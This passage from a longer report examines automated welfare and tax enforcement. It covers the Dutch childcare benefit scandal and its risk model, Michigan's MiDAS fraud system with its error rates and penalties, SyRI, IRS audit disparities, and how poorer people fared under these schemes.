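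The other case began with two identity numbers that had turned up in an earlier fraud. Staff searched for all the Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013, found 363, and decided to write to 246 they considered risky.

The tax authority was slow to admit any of this. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. In May 2018 the benefits office's computer system still listed 1.4 million people with a second nationality. The office's director conceded in April 2019 that the 2017 statement had been incorrect or incomplete.

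### The gross-negligence label and the blacklist

Parents who owed money could normally ask for a personal repayment plan, but not if officials decided the debt was due to intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, according to the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag. For the family in the example, that meant €500 a month. If parents fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

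Officials often applied this label without investigating the parent's intent. Amnesty International describes two thresholds that officials used for people they already regarded as fraudsters: receiving more than €10,000 in benefits in a year, or having more than €3,000 to repay. They adopted the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for repayment plans faster. A family with several children in daycare could easily receive €10,000 a year. The family in the example received €12,000, which is above the first threshold. It would exceed the second only because of the all-or-nothing rule, since under a proportional rule it would owe €240.

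In late 2019 officials told the state secretary, Menno Snel, that the tax authority had refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan because of the label. In many of these cases no second official had checked the decision. A common reason for the label was that a parent had been late in reporting that their child had left daycare.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, or "fraud signalling facility"). It held the names of about 270,000 people when the authority took it offline in February 2020. Officials could add someone on suspicion alone, and people generally did not know they were on it. Those listed could be refused a repayment plan or help with their debts. The list covered taxes as well as benefits, so 270,000 is not the number of parents in the childcare scandal. The government later conceded that the list had not complied with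 data protection law.

### How much of this did the algorithm do?

| Step | What software did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Award | Calculated the benefit and issued routine decisions | Reviewed the applications picked for a check |
| Selection | Scored new applications and changes | Chose childcare agencies to investigate, based on tips |
| Investigation | Supplied records that staff asked for | Searched by nationality, demanded documents and judged them |
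| Stopping payment | Held back payment on high-scoring applications | Stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents |
| Repayment | Processed routine settlements | Set benefits to zero over small gaps in the evidence |
| Labels | Stored the blacklist | Added names to it and decided who had been grossly negligent |

The timing also suggests that the algorithm was not the main cause. In the system's early years, before the model existed, officials were already stopping benefits for whole groups of parents and reclaiming the full amount over small faults. Early in 2013 the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, received a note about the large sums demanded from parents who had used an agency called Appelbloesem. The model came into use that same year. CAF staff occasionally looked up the risk scores of parents in a case, but the tax authority said they did not use the model to choose cases.

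The regulator found that an official reviewed the applications the model selected, but some accounts describe a fully automatic process. A summary published by the University of Antwerp says that benefits stopped automatically when an algorithm found the slightest error, and that no official reviewed the people whom the model had marked as potential fraudsters. The summary's warning that automation magnifies the flaws of an existing process is better supported. A high score brought a parent to the attention of an office that could demand repayment of a year's benefit because of a missing receipt.

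Amnesty's report did much to make the algorithm famous, but Amnesty is more careful in describing the algorithm's role than many people who cite the report. It calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal, and in its answers to questions about the report it describes risk profiling as one of many government errors. Amnesty worked from official documents and did not interview victims or examine their files.

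No inquiry traced parents from a high risk score to a demand for repayment. The regulator studied how the office used nationality, but not the size of the debts that followed. The MPs who reported in 2020 studied the all-or-nothing rule, the group investigations and the gross-negligence label, but risk profiles and blacklists were outside their remit. The evidence therefore shows that the model discriminated and that most of the system worked without it, but not what share of the affected families the model selected.

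The 2020 committee found that the benefits office, parliament, the cabinet and the administrative courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that parents had stood no chance for years.

### What happened to the families

According to the University of Antwerp, the tax authority reclaimed the full benefit from an estimated 35,000 parents, and the average demand was between €27,500 and €30,000. Over 24 months, that is around €1,200 a month. By June 2021 an even larger number of parents, about 42,000, had come forward as victims, and the government was also paying compensation to about 70,000 children. *Minder beloven, meer doen* ("Promise less, do more"), a committee's review of the compensation effort, referred only to tens of thousands of victims.

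These totals include different groups of people. The tax authority had not necessarily wronged every parent who came forward, and compensation was open to parents hurt by the strict rules as well as those whom officials had suspected of fraud. The totals therefore don't show how many parents owed nothing.

The debts pushed families into poverty and bankruptcy. Some parents lost their jobs or their homes, and others became ill or divorced. Low-income families were especially vulnerable because they received larger benefits and so had more to repay.

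The authorities also placed 1,675 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The scandal did not necessarily cause all of these placements, since families with debts, low incomes and other problems come into contact with child protection services more often anyway. When the office compared affected families with similar unaffected families, it found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more frequent.

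Because that comparison uses averages, it cannot rule out that a demand for €30,000 was decisive for some families. Case records may not settle the question either, because child protection workers often did not thoroughly analyze why a family was in trouble, and so left its poverty and debts unaddressed.

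## How did Michigan's MiDAS system find fraud where there was none?

To penalise someone for fraud, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to establish that it had overpaid them and that they had deliberately deceived it. The agency programmed MiDAS to determine overpayment largely by averaging wages, as Australia's department did. MiDAS determined intent with a multiple-choice form, and treated anyone who did not return the form in time as guilty.

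### Why the state bought the system

Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3% during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency could not cover the surge in claims and by 2010 owed the federal government $3.8 billion. In March 2011 the state's Auditor General estimated that missed overpayments and fraud had cost $260 million (Pluta, 2011, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*). The agency disputed some of the fraud the auditor thought it had missed.

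The agency also needed to replace its 30-year-old mainframe. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service and more accurate data among the stated goals for the new system. The agency hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to oversee the project and two software companies, FAST Enterprises and SAS Institute, to build MiDAS and its fraud detection software. The system cost about $47 million.

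The agency wanted MiDAS to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. A state report said the system was designed to run efficiently and without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

### Spreading a quarter's wages over 13 weeks

A fraud case usually began when a former employer objected to the claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between the benefits a person drew and the wages an employer reported. According to Judge Batchelder's partial dissent to the 2023 appeals court ruling, published by FindLaw, the wage records covered a whole quarter, while the agency paid benefits by the week. MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13 and treated the person as having earned that amount every week. The two judges in the majority ruled for the officials but agreed that this "income spreading" made no sense.

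Suppose someone earns $650 a week for the first eight weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims a benefit of $362 a week for the remaining five:

- wages for the quarter: 8 × $650 = $5,200
- wages after spreading: $5,200 ÷ 13 = $400 a week
- supposed overpayment: 5 × $362 = $1,810
- fourfold penalty: 4 × $1,810 = $7,240
- total demand before interest: $9,050

The person earned nothing in the five weeks of the claim and owes nothing. Spreading their earnings makes it look as if they earned $400 in each of those weeks and hid it. The example treats the whole benefit as repayable, as Batchelder's does.

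Spreading wages over a quarter is less crude than Robodebt's averaging over a year, since it can't assign spring wages to the autumn. But it still assigns wages to weeks when people had no job, because most people lose or find work partway through a quarter.

An employer's weekly pay records would have cleared the person in the example, but such records could also lead to a false finding of fraud. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who worked part-time while drawing benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income. The employer reported what she actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS recorded a fraud finding without human review. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

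### How silence became proof of fraud

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire titled "Request for Information Relative to Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification". The word "fraud" did not appear on it. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "No". The result depended on which of eight possible answers the claimant gave to the second question, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?"

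| Claimant's response | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Found fraud |
| Had not been paid yet when reporting; reported net instead of gross pay; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported earnings | Found an overpayment, but no fraud |
| Other | Took the case out of the automatic process |
| No response in time | Found fraud |

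No option let people say that they were entitled to the benefit because they met its conditions. For the person in the worked example, the only safe answer was "Other". They could attach payslips, but MiDAS ignored any evidence or explanation unless they chose "Other". MiDAS treated the answer "I needed the money" as an admission of fraud, although most people who have lost a job do need the money.

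The deadline for responding was short, and it included time in the post on the form that Batchelder quotes. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, later found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from a failure to respond.

An unanswered letter may justify deciding a case on the available records, but it isn't evidence that the person meant to deceive anyone, particularly if the agency doesn't know whether the letter arrived. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency who later led its policy group, testified that he had recommended against using these decision trees to find fraud and that his advice was not followed, according to the 2021 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. He thought a finding of fraud needed substantial evidence. He still drafted the agency's later letter to the Department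 of Labor, which argued that federal rules did not prohibit automatic decisions.

### Penalties, interest and seizure

The agency announced its finding in two notices and a third letter that stated the sum due. It sent all three on the same day in separate envelopes, and none mentioned the others.

Geskey testified that Michigan's fourfold penalty was the highest in the country and that most states charged 10% to 15%. At 15%, the penalty in the worked example would be about $270 instead of $7,240. The Department of Labor found that most of Michigan's recovery actions were for more than $10,000 and some for more than $180,000.

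Interest accrued at 1% a month, which adds about $90 to a debt of $9,050 in the first month and $1,150 in the first year. Batchelder gives a harsher example, in which the agency discovers a supposed $400 overpayment after four years and demands $3,232, including four years of interest. That may overstate the usual charge, because a restitution letter she quotes includes no interest for the time before the letter. It demands $35,475, of which $7,095 is benefits and $28,380 is a penalty, and warns that interest accrues at 1% a month.

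Once the 30-day deadline to protest had passed, MiDAS mailed monthly statements, set up payment plans and started taking tax refunds. Before wages were seized, staff checked whether the person had fallen behind and sent a warning letter. But the collection unit did not examine whether the debt was valid, and its head testified that she had no power to stop collection. When people called to dispute the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

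### Old claims and old addresses

MiDAS checked old claims as well as new ones. A lawyer for the state told a judge that it searched six years back, into the recession, according to the Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017). It could therefore accuse someone in 2013 of committing fraud in 2007.

Many of these people had been back at work for years and had no reason to expect mail from the unemployment agency. The software used the address in its records, and nobody checked that it was current. The post office returned thousands of letters, which the agency did not follow up, and the agency never mailed many others. Other claimants got an email telling them to check their online account, without mentioning fraud. The appeals court's majority thought such vague emails might be a sensible way to protect privacy. That argument is fair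 for people who still use their accounts, but much weaker for someone who last logged in several years earlier.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, discovered that she owed $34,475 when she read her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, learned of the fraud finding against her about 18 months later, when the agency intercepted her federal tax refund.

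Some of these practices may be older than MiDAS. David Vela lost his job in 2009, returned to work in 2010 and moved house in 2011. According to *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, by the Michigan AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, the agency posted an accusation to his unused online account in 2012. He first heard of it when the agency began taking his wages to collect more than $25,000. A judge eventually cleared him. The federation blames the automated system, but MiDAS did not open to claimants until October 2013. If the 2012 date is right, the agency was accusing people through unused accounts before then.

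### Records the software could not read

Some people had answered correctly and on time, but MiDAS could not access their answers. The Detroit Free Press found evidence of this in judges' decisions and internal records. Government Technology republished its article as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

One problem was the move from the old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, told the agency that he had quit his job in August 2013. MiDAS came online less than two months later and accused him of fraud. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that Kester had reported everything accurately, and the judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". In May 2014, CSG warned the agency that the original documents for cases converted from the old system were often no longer available.

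MiDAS also could not read faxes, which the agency scanned into a separate filing system. As a result, a claimant named Nathan Gazza received a fraud finding even though he had sent in his form. In another case, the agency accused a man of fraud because he had not registered for work. The agency requires registration before it pays benefits, but it had paid him anyway. The judge called the agency's evidence "laughable" because failing to register does not improve anyone's chances of getting benefits.

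The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had a data problem. Nobody has published how many false findings came from lost records, so it is hard to compare the effect of lost records with that of income spreading and unanswered letters.

Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015. She testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The Department of Labor warned her in September that an automated system was not allowed to make such determinations, and formally found in November that the agency had broken federal law. The agency kept MiDAS for its other work. In December 2023 it was still planning to replace the system, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

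### What the error rates counted

The 93% error rate that people often quote for MiDAS comes from a review of 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud cases that the system flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015. The agency overturned 20,965 of those findings and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* reports both the 93% and the 53,633, and people sometimes quote them together. Applying the rate to every flagged case would give almost 50,000 wrong findings, which is more than any review confirmed.

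The appeals court dissent credits this review to the Auditor General, but the agency announced it as its own work, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

The agency went on to review the rest, including cases that MiDAS had started and staff had then worked on. It gave the final results in August 2017, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The main counts are these:

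| Results published | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 that the computer had decided | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement (partial results) | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 that the computer had decided | 85% |
| August 2017 | 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator | 44% |

In total, the August review overturned 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The review left out 4,955 cases that had already ended in an appeal. Adding those gives 67,739, one fewer than the number of fraud adjudications the state later reported in the Cahoo case. The agency did not explain why its total had grown from 53,633.

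If the 40,195 cases include the 22,427 from the first review, the agency overturned about 74% of the additional ones. Either the first batch was unusually bad or the agency judged the later cases more strictly, so the fall from 93% to 85% does not mean that MiDAS improved. The lower rate for cases that reached an investigator is also hard to interpret, because the agency did not choose those cases at random.

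An overturned fraud finding is not necessarily a false positive, since the person may still have owed something. The agency said that in most of the reversals people had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to commit fraud. Its own interim figures make this hard to verify. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave the reasons for the 6,872 reversals so far among cases with staff involvement:

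- 72% rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed
- in 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information
- in 7.5%, the agency already had information that had arrived after the decision
- in 5%, there had been no overpayment
- in 0.5%, the hearing office had sent the case back

The agency reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and it said employers were often reluctant to supply one. Without the breakdown, nobody could tell whether the person had worked in the weeks they claimed benefits for. Some probably had, and others were like the person in the worked example. The reviews show that the agency could not support most of its fraud findings, but not how many of the accused owed nothing.

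The number of people wrongly accused of fraud is also uncertain. Carr puts it at about 40,000, but the agency gave that figure in May 2017 as the number of people whose cases it was reviewing. By August it had raised that count to 49,910. If the reversals were spread evenly among those people, the agency wrongly accused about 35,000 of them.

### What the auditors found

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General published two critical audits in 2016. The first, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), came out in February and covered the results of appeals. FOX 17 reported that judges had affirmed only 8% of the unemployment agency's fraud findings, compared with 21% of its decisions in other cases. The number of appeals waiting for a judge had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit's findings and was already carrying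 out most of the recommendations.

The Michigan AFL-CIO took the 8% to mean that the computer had falsely convicted innocent workers 92% of the time. But the other 92% included cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, as well as those they reversed or dismissed. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than people who don't. In 2015 the agency took back 8,500 cases waiting for a judge, and by September its staff had reviewed 7,328 of them and affirmed a similar share, 8%, as fraud, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

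The April audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before making a fraud finding, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Batchelder writes that the auditors also found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number printed on its fraud letters. In February 2020, the auditors found that the agency still had trouble answering its phones, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

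### Where the penalties went

Michigan pays unemployment benefits from a trust fund that it cannot use for anything else. Penalties and interest go into a separate contingent fund, which normally pays to run the state agency responsible for unemployment insurance and job training. State officials told the Detroit Free Press that the balance of penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $160 million in December 2016.

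Batchelder writes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million during its brief use of MiDAS. According to the complaint in the case, as summarised in the district court's 2018 ruling, the fund grew by the same amount over a longer period, from late 2012 to October 2016. That period began before the automatic fraud decisions and ended more than a year after they stopped, although the agency was still collecting the resulting debts.

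The growth does not prove that officials designed MiDAS to raise money, and some of the penalties may have come from people who had committed fraud. But the agency kept the penalties in a fund that helped pay its own costs, so it had little financial reason to ask whether it was issuing too many. In January 2017, while the agency was still reviewing cases, the governor signed a law that moved $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. His spokeswoman said earlier administrations had made similar transfers and that the state could repay the fund if refunds drained it.

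By August 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). That is about an eighth of what the fund had held the previous December. The refunds were small partly because the agency had never collected anything from many of the people it accused. In May 2017 it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases that had involved staff. State officials did not know how much of the fund had come from people who had done nothing wrong.

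## Were poorer people hit harder, and how do we know?

In the Netherlands, poorer people were clearly hit harder. The families harmed in the childcare benefit scandal were much poorer than other parents on the same benefit, even before the tax authority pursued them. For Australia and Michigan, the argument depends more on how the benefits and the software worked than on counts of victims by income.

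People who argue that automated checks hurt the poor may mean any of four things:

- governments check poorer people more often
- the checks go wrong more often when the person is poor
- the same mistake does more harm to a poorer person
- poorer people are less able to get a mistake corrected

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a system that was wrong equally often about everyone it checked would still harm more poor people than better-off people if it checked more of them.

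### Who gets checked?

A government can only reclaim a benefit from someone who received it, so the rules of each benefit determine who can face a demand for repayment. Australian income support falls as earnings rise, so nearly everyone affected by Robodebt had been on a low income for at least part of the period under review. They were not necessarily still poor when the government demanded repayment. Deanna Amato, for example, was working in local government by then.

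Michigan's unemployment insurance covers people who have lost a job, including those who earned good wages. Many of the people MiDAS accused had already found work again. Dutch childcare benefit is open to families at every income level, so the tax authority had to choose whom to check, and its risk model mostly selected poor families.

Parliament learned late that the model used income as an indicator and that low-income families were over-represented among its highest scores. The junior finance minister disclosed this on 26 November 2021 in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Three days earlier, the Socialist MP Renske Leijten had complained in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that journalists had once again received information before MPs.

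According to a government analysis from April 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 82.3% of the thousand highest-scoring childcare applications in one month of 2019 came from families with incomes under €20,000, compared with 7.3% of the rest. A low-income family's odds of being in the top thousand were therefore about 59 times those of a better-off family. The analysis also reports that between 2015 and 2019, the applicants the model selected had an average income of €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all recipients.

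Low-income families were checked more often partly because they receive the largest benefits and so risk having to repay the most. That makes some sense if the aim is to prevent large repayments. But the model also gave weight to how much parents paid toward childcare themselves, because officials had found more mistakes among those who paid little. By law, the poorest families pay only 4% of the cost, so this indicator partly measured how poor they were. The Dutch Ministry of Finance conceded that it could not rule out bias. Staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield, but they did not properly examine whom it was selecting until late 2019, when they stopped using it.

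The benefits office later reported in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* that the model selected 26,054 childcare benefit applications from 20,022 people between 2014 and 2019. That is about 4,300 applications a year, far more than the 1,200 implied by the data protection regulator's figure of 100 a month. The government has since recognised 4,451 of these people as victims of the scandal. By July 2022 it had recognised more than 25,000 victims in all, so the model had selected fewer than one in five of them. This excludes selections in 2013, for which the records are incomplete.

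The model may have influenced other cases too. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) corrected an earlier statement to parliament, acknowledging that officials had passed risk scores to the team that helped decide when to open group investigations into childcare agencies.

### SyRI and the "problem neighbourhoods"

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), searched for fraud in particular districts. The Hague District Court (2020) described how it worked:

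1. Municipalities, the tax authority or other agencies asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a joint project.
2. A foundation combined the agencies' records, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, benefits and health insurance.
3. The foundation decoded the records that matched and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate.
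4. The analysts decided which cases deserved an investigation, and the minister reported those people to the agencies.

The government did not tell people individually that it had reported them, though they could ask. The inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which it called "neighbourhood-oriented". Projects after 2015 covered areas such as the Afrikaander district and Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam, Schalkwijk in Haarlem, and "vulnerable neighbourhoods" in Capelle aan den IJssel. The government said this approach was meant to improve living conditions and that its teams also offered support to residents who avoided care.

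In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, according to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The judges noted that the government had used SyRI exclusively in "problem neighborhoods", according to OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website. Human Rights Watch (2020) called this a potential proxy for discrimination. The ruling is good evidence of where the government looked for fraud, but the choice of districts doesn't show how often SyRI was wrong about the people who lived there.

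### How do governments check better-off people?

Tax offices also use software to choose whom to check, and they deal with people at every income level. In the United States, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had recently audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest. These equal rates did not reflect how often each group misreported its taxes. Audits of randomly chosen returns, which avoid the distortion of looking only at suspicious ones, showed that misreporting becomes steadily more common as income rises and that the average correction was largest in the top tenth of earners. Most audits of low earners were done by post before the IRS paid a refund, which is probably much cheaper than examining a wealthy person's finances.

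In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it did not use race to choose whom to audit. Tax returns do not record race, so they estimated it from people's names and where they lived. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers.

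The researchers also simulated other ways to choose whom to audit. Looking for the largest sums of unpaid tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black taxpayers more often than others. Looking for wrongly claimed credits, or trying to avoid audits that find nothing, tended to increase the audit rate for Black taxpayers. An agency can thus change who gets audited by changing what its software looks for. In 2023 the IRS said that its own early research supported the finding of a disparity and announced a substantial cut in postal audits of these credits.

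Automated enforcement also reaches businesses. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) issued more than 84,000 director penalty notices in one financial year, according to *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026). These notices can make directors personally liable for their company's unpaid tax. A tax specialist questioned how the ATO could issue so many, and the ATO replied that it did not use AI to make compliance decisions.

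### Did the mistakes fall mainly on poorer people?

Robodebt's averaging produced false debts mainly for people with uneven earnings. Many of them were poor, but low pay alone did not cause the error.

Among people with equally irregular work, averaging produced larger false debts for those with higher wages. In the earlier example, a job that paid $2,000 a fortnight for half the year led to a false debt of $6,630. If the job had paid $600 a fortnight, the average over the year would have been $300, and the false debt $1,170. At $300 a fortnight or less, there would have been no false debt, because the average would not have exceeded the $150 limit.

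The Dutch evidence is more direct. The national statistics office compared victims of the scandal with other recipients in CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022). It used their circumstances in the year before the tax authority first wronged them, so the scandal itself cannot explain these differences:

| In the year before | Victims | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Household income in the lowest fifth | 44% | 11% |
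| Household income in the highest fifth | 4% | 26% |
| Single-parent household | 48% | 14% |
| Debts greater than assets | 73% | 39% |
| Someone in the household behind on health insurance | 26% | 2% |
| Born in the Netherlands to two Dutch-born parents | 29% | 78% |

The comparison covers 4,100 victims from 2012 to 2018 and about 1.26 million other people. It includes only victims who had come forward and whose files officials had fully reviewed. It may also overstate the income gap somewhat, because parents qualified for the standard €30,000 compensation only if at least €1,500 was at stake. Low-income families received larger benefits, so they would have reached that threshold more easily.

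Most households affected by the Dutch scandal lived mainly on wages. In an earlier table of 10,270 of these households, published in the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Deelpublicatie CBS kenmerken gedupeerde gezinnen kinderopvangtoeslagenaffaire* (2022), wages were the main income for about 56%, and social assistance or similar support was the main income for about 20%. About 71% of the applicants were migrants or children of migrants.

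Income and migration background overlap, so CBS also estimated how strongly each was linked to becoming a victim when other factors were equal. The odds were about six times as high in the lowest income fifth as in the highest. They were about nine times as high for parents of Turkish or Surinamese origin as for parents of Dutch origin, and seven times as high for those from the Dutch Caribbean. Poverty alone therefore does not explain why so many victims came from migrant families.

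The model's citizenship indicator did not affect Dutch Caribbean parents, but the model also used the time since a person had received their citizen service number. The median time was two years among the childcare applicants it selected and 28 years among all recipients. This indicator could have raised the scores of Dutch citizens who had recently moved from the islands. Officials' suspicions about families with Caribbean roots may also have contributed.

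It is harder to tell whether the benefits office made more mistakes per check on poor families or only checked more of them. Of the childcare applications the model selected, officials stopped the benefit in 39% of cases, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and increased it in 7%. Some of these cuts may have been due to missing paperwork rather than excessive claims, since parents sent no documents in response to 43% of the office's letters. In about two-thirds of the cases where officials stopped the benefit, they had asked for documents by letter but never sent a reminder.

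In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office later examined whether officials had been harsher on people the model selected. Its staff compared 1,200 of these people's files with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. Two outside professors reviewed the method. Officials had telephoned someone about the case in 140 of the files the model selected and 83 of the others. When childcare applicants failed to reply fully, officials sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model-selected group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

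This is useful evidence against the idea that a high score made officials unusually severe. But the office also considered people in the childcare comparison group risky, because their benefits were large, and officials applied the same strict rules to both groups. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The study also did not recheck whether each decision was correct, so it cannot show whether wrong decisions were more common for poorer applicants.

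### What does the same mistake cost?

Under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, a poorer family could owe more for exactly the same fault. Suppose two families each spend €15,000 on childcare and both forget to sign the contract. The state pays 96% for the poorer family and 33.3% for the richer one:

- demand to the poorer family: 96% of €15,000 = €14,400
- demand to the richer family: 33.3% of €15,000 = €4,995

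If the poorer family earns €20,000 a year, it would have to come up with 72% of that. It is also less likely to have savings, given that nearly three-quarters of the victims already had more debts than assets.

The actual cuts show a similar difference in scale. Checks on applicants selected by the model reduced their childcare benefit for the year by an average of €4,488, about 30% of their average income. The same cut would have been 12% of the average recipient's income.

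However, CBS found no evidence of extra child protection measures, even when it looked separately at low-income families, single parents and families with a migration background. It did not know how much each family had to repay, and it did not study stress, health or later finances.

### Who can get a mistake corrected?

Few of the Dutch parents whom the model selected challenged the result. Officials stopped or reduced the benefit in 16,336 childcare cases. All the selected applications together led to 1,619 objections and 206 appeals, so at most about one cut in ten led to an objection. These numbers do not prove that poverty kept people from objecting, because some parents may have accepted that the cut was correct, and there is no matching figure for better-off parents.

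A recent Australian dispute shows how quickly a government can respond to business owners. The tax office imposes the superannuation guarantee charge (SGC) on employers who pay too little or too late into their workers' pension accounts. In 2026 it sent employers "nudge" letters about this charge. Accountants were complaining by 21 September (Tse, *‘Aggressive’ SGC letters from the ATO come rolling in*, 2026), and by 29 October MPs had questioned the tax office about alleged data-matching failures (Tse, *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga*, 2026).

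On 17 November, eight weeks after the September report, Treasurer Jim Chalmers confirmed that the office had paused the letters while it improved its processes, according to Tse's *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (2026). Robodebt's averaging, by contrast, continued for almost three years after the whistleblower's January 2017 report.

The employers had accountants who could spot a problem and a trade press that reported it. They could also organise. *Small businesses rally against ATO crackdown* (Santhebennur, 2026) describes a convoy of lorries that circled Parliament House later in November, as part of a wider campaign over tax debts. But not all small business owners are well off, and the government might have moved faster for other reasons. Critics were calling the letters another Robodebt, a comparison ministers would want to avoid after a royal commission. Pausing a warning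 letter is also easier than giving up forecast savings. And the pause may cost workers money, some of them low-paid, since employers fail to pay more than $7 billion of the $120 billion in pension contributions due each year.

### Eubanks and Alston

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known case that automation singles out the poor. She argued that automated welfare systems form a "digital poorhouse" that continues an old practice of monitoring and punishing people who need help. One of her examples was Indiana, which automated its welfare applications and treated missing paperwork as a failure to cooperate. The Dutch and Michigan schemes worked in a similar way.

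Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in 2019 of a "digital welfare dystopia". He argued that governments use the language of efficiency to justify cutting benefits and watching claimants more closely. His brief in the SyRI case, as quoted by the American Society of International Law, warned of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

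The Dutch data strongly support what both writers say about who gets watched, and American audit figures show a similar pattern in taxation. The evidence that officials meant to punish the poor is weaker. The stated aim of the Dutch risk model was to protect families, and Michigan applied its harshest penalties in a programme for people who had recently held jobs. Alston's point about money fits Robodebt well, since officials promoted the scheme as a way to save money.

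## Why did challenges by the people affected not stop the schemes?

Most people who received a false demand never appealed. In Australia and Michigan, those who did usually fared well, but each win settled only that person's case, and the agencies kept making the same kind of demand to others. In the Netherlands, the obstacle for parents was that the highest administrative court agreed with the benefits office's interpretation of the law until October 2019.

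### Who appealed, and how did they fare?

Australians could take a Robodebt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for a merits review, which was free for social security claimants, but hardly anyone did. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) estimates that about one in 2,000 debts reached the tribunal. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, isn't a detached observer, because he sat on the tribunal and ruled against income averaging. But his estimate draws on a list of cases compiled by the royal commission's staff. Robodebt cases weren't labelled, so finding them meant searching debt files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings.

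The few people who reached the tribunal did well. Between 2016 and 2022 it questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to a speech by the judge who then led it (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). People therefore succeeded on this point about 79% of the time. Some of the 431 decisions found only that the department had not shown its figures to be accurate. Carney counts about 210 decisions that held the debts unlawful.

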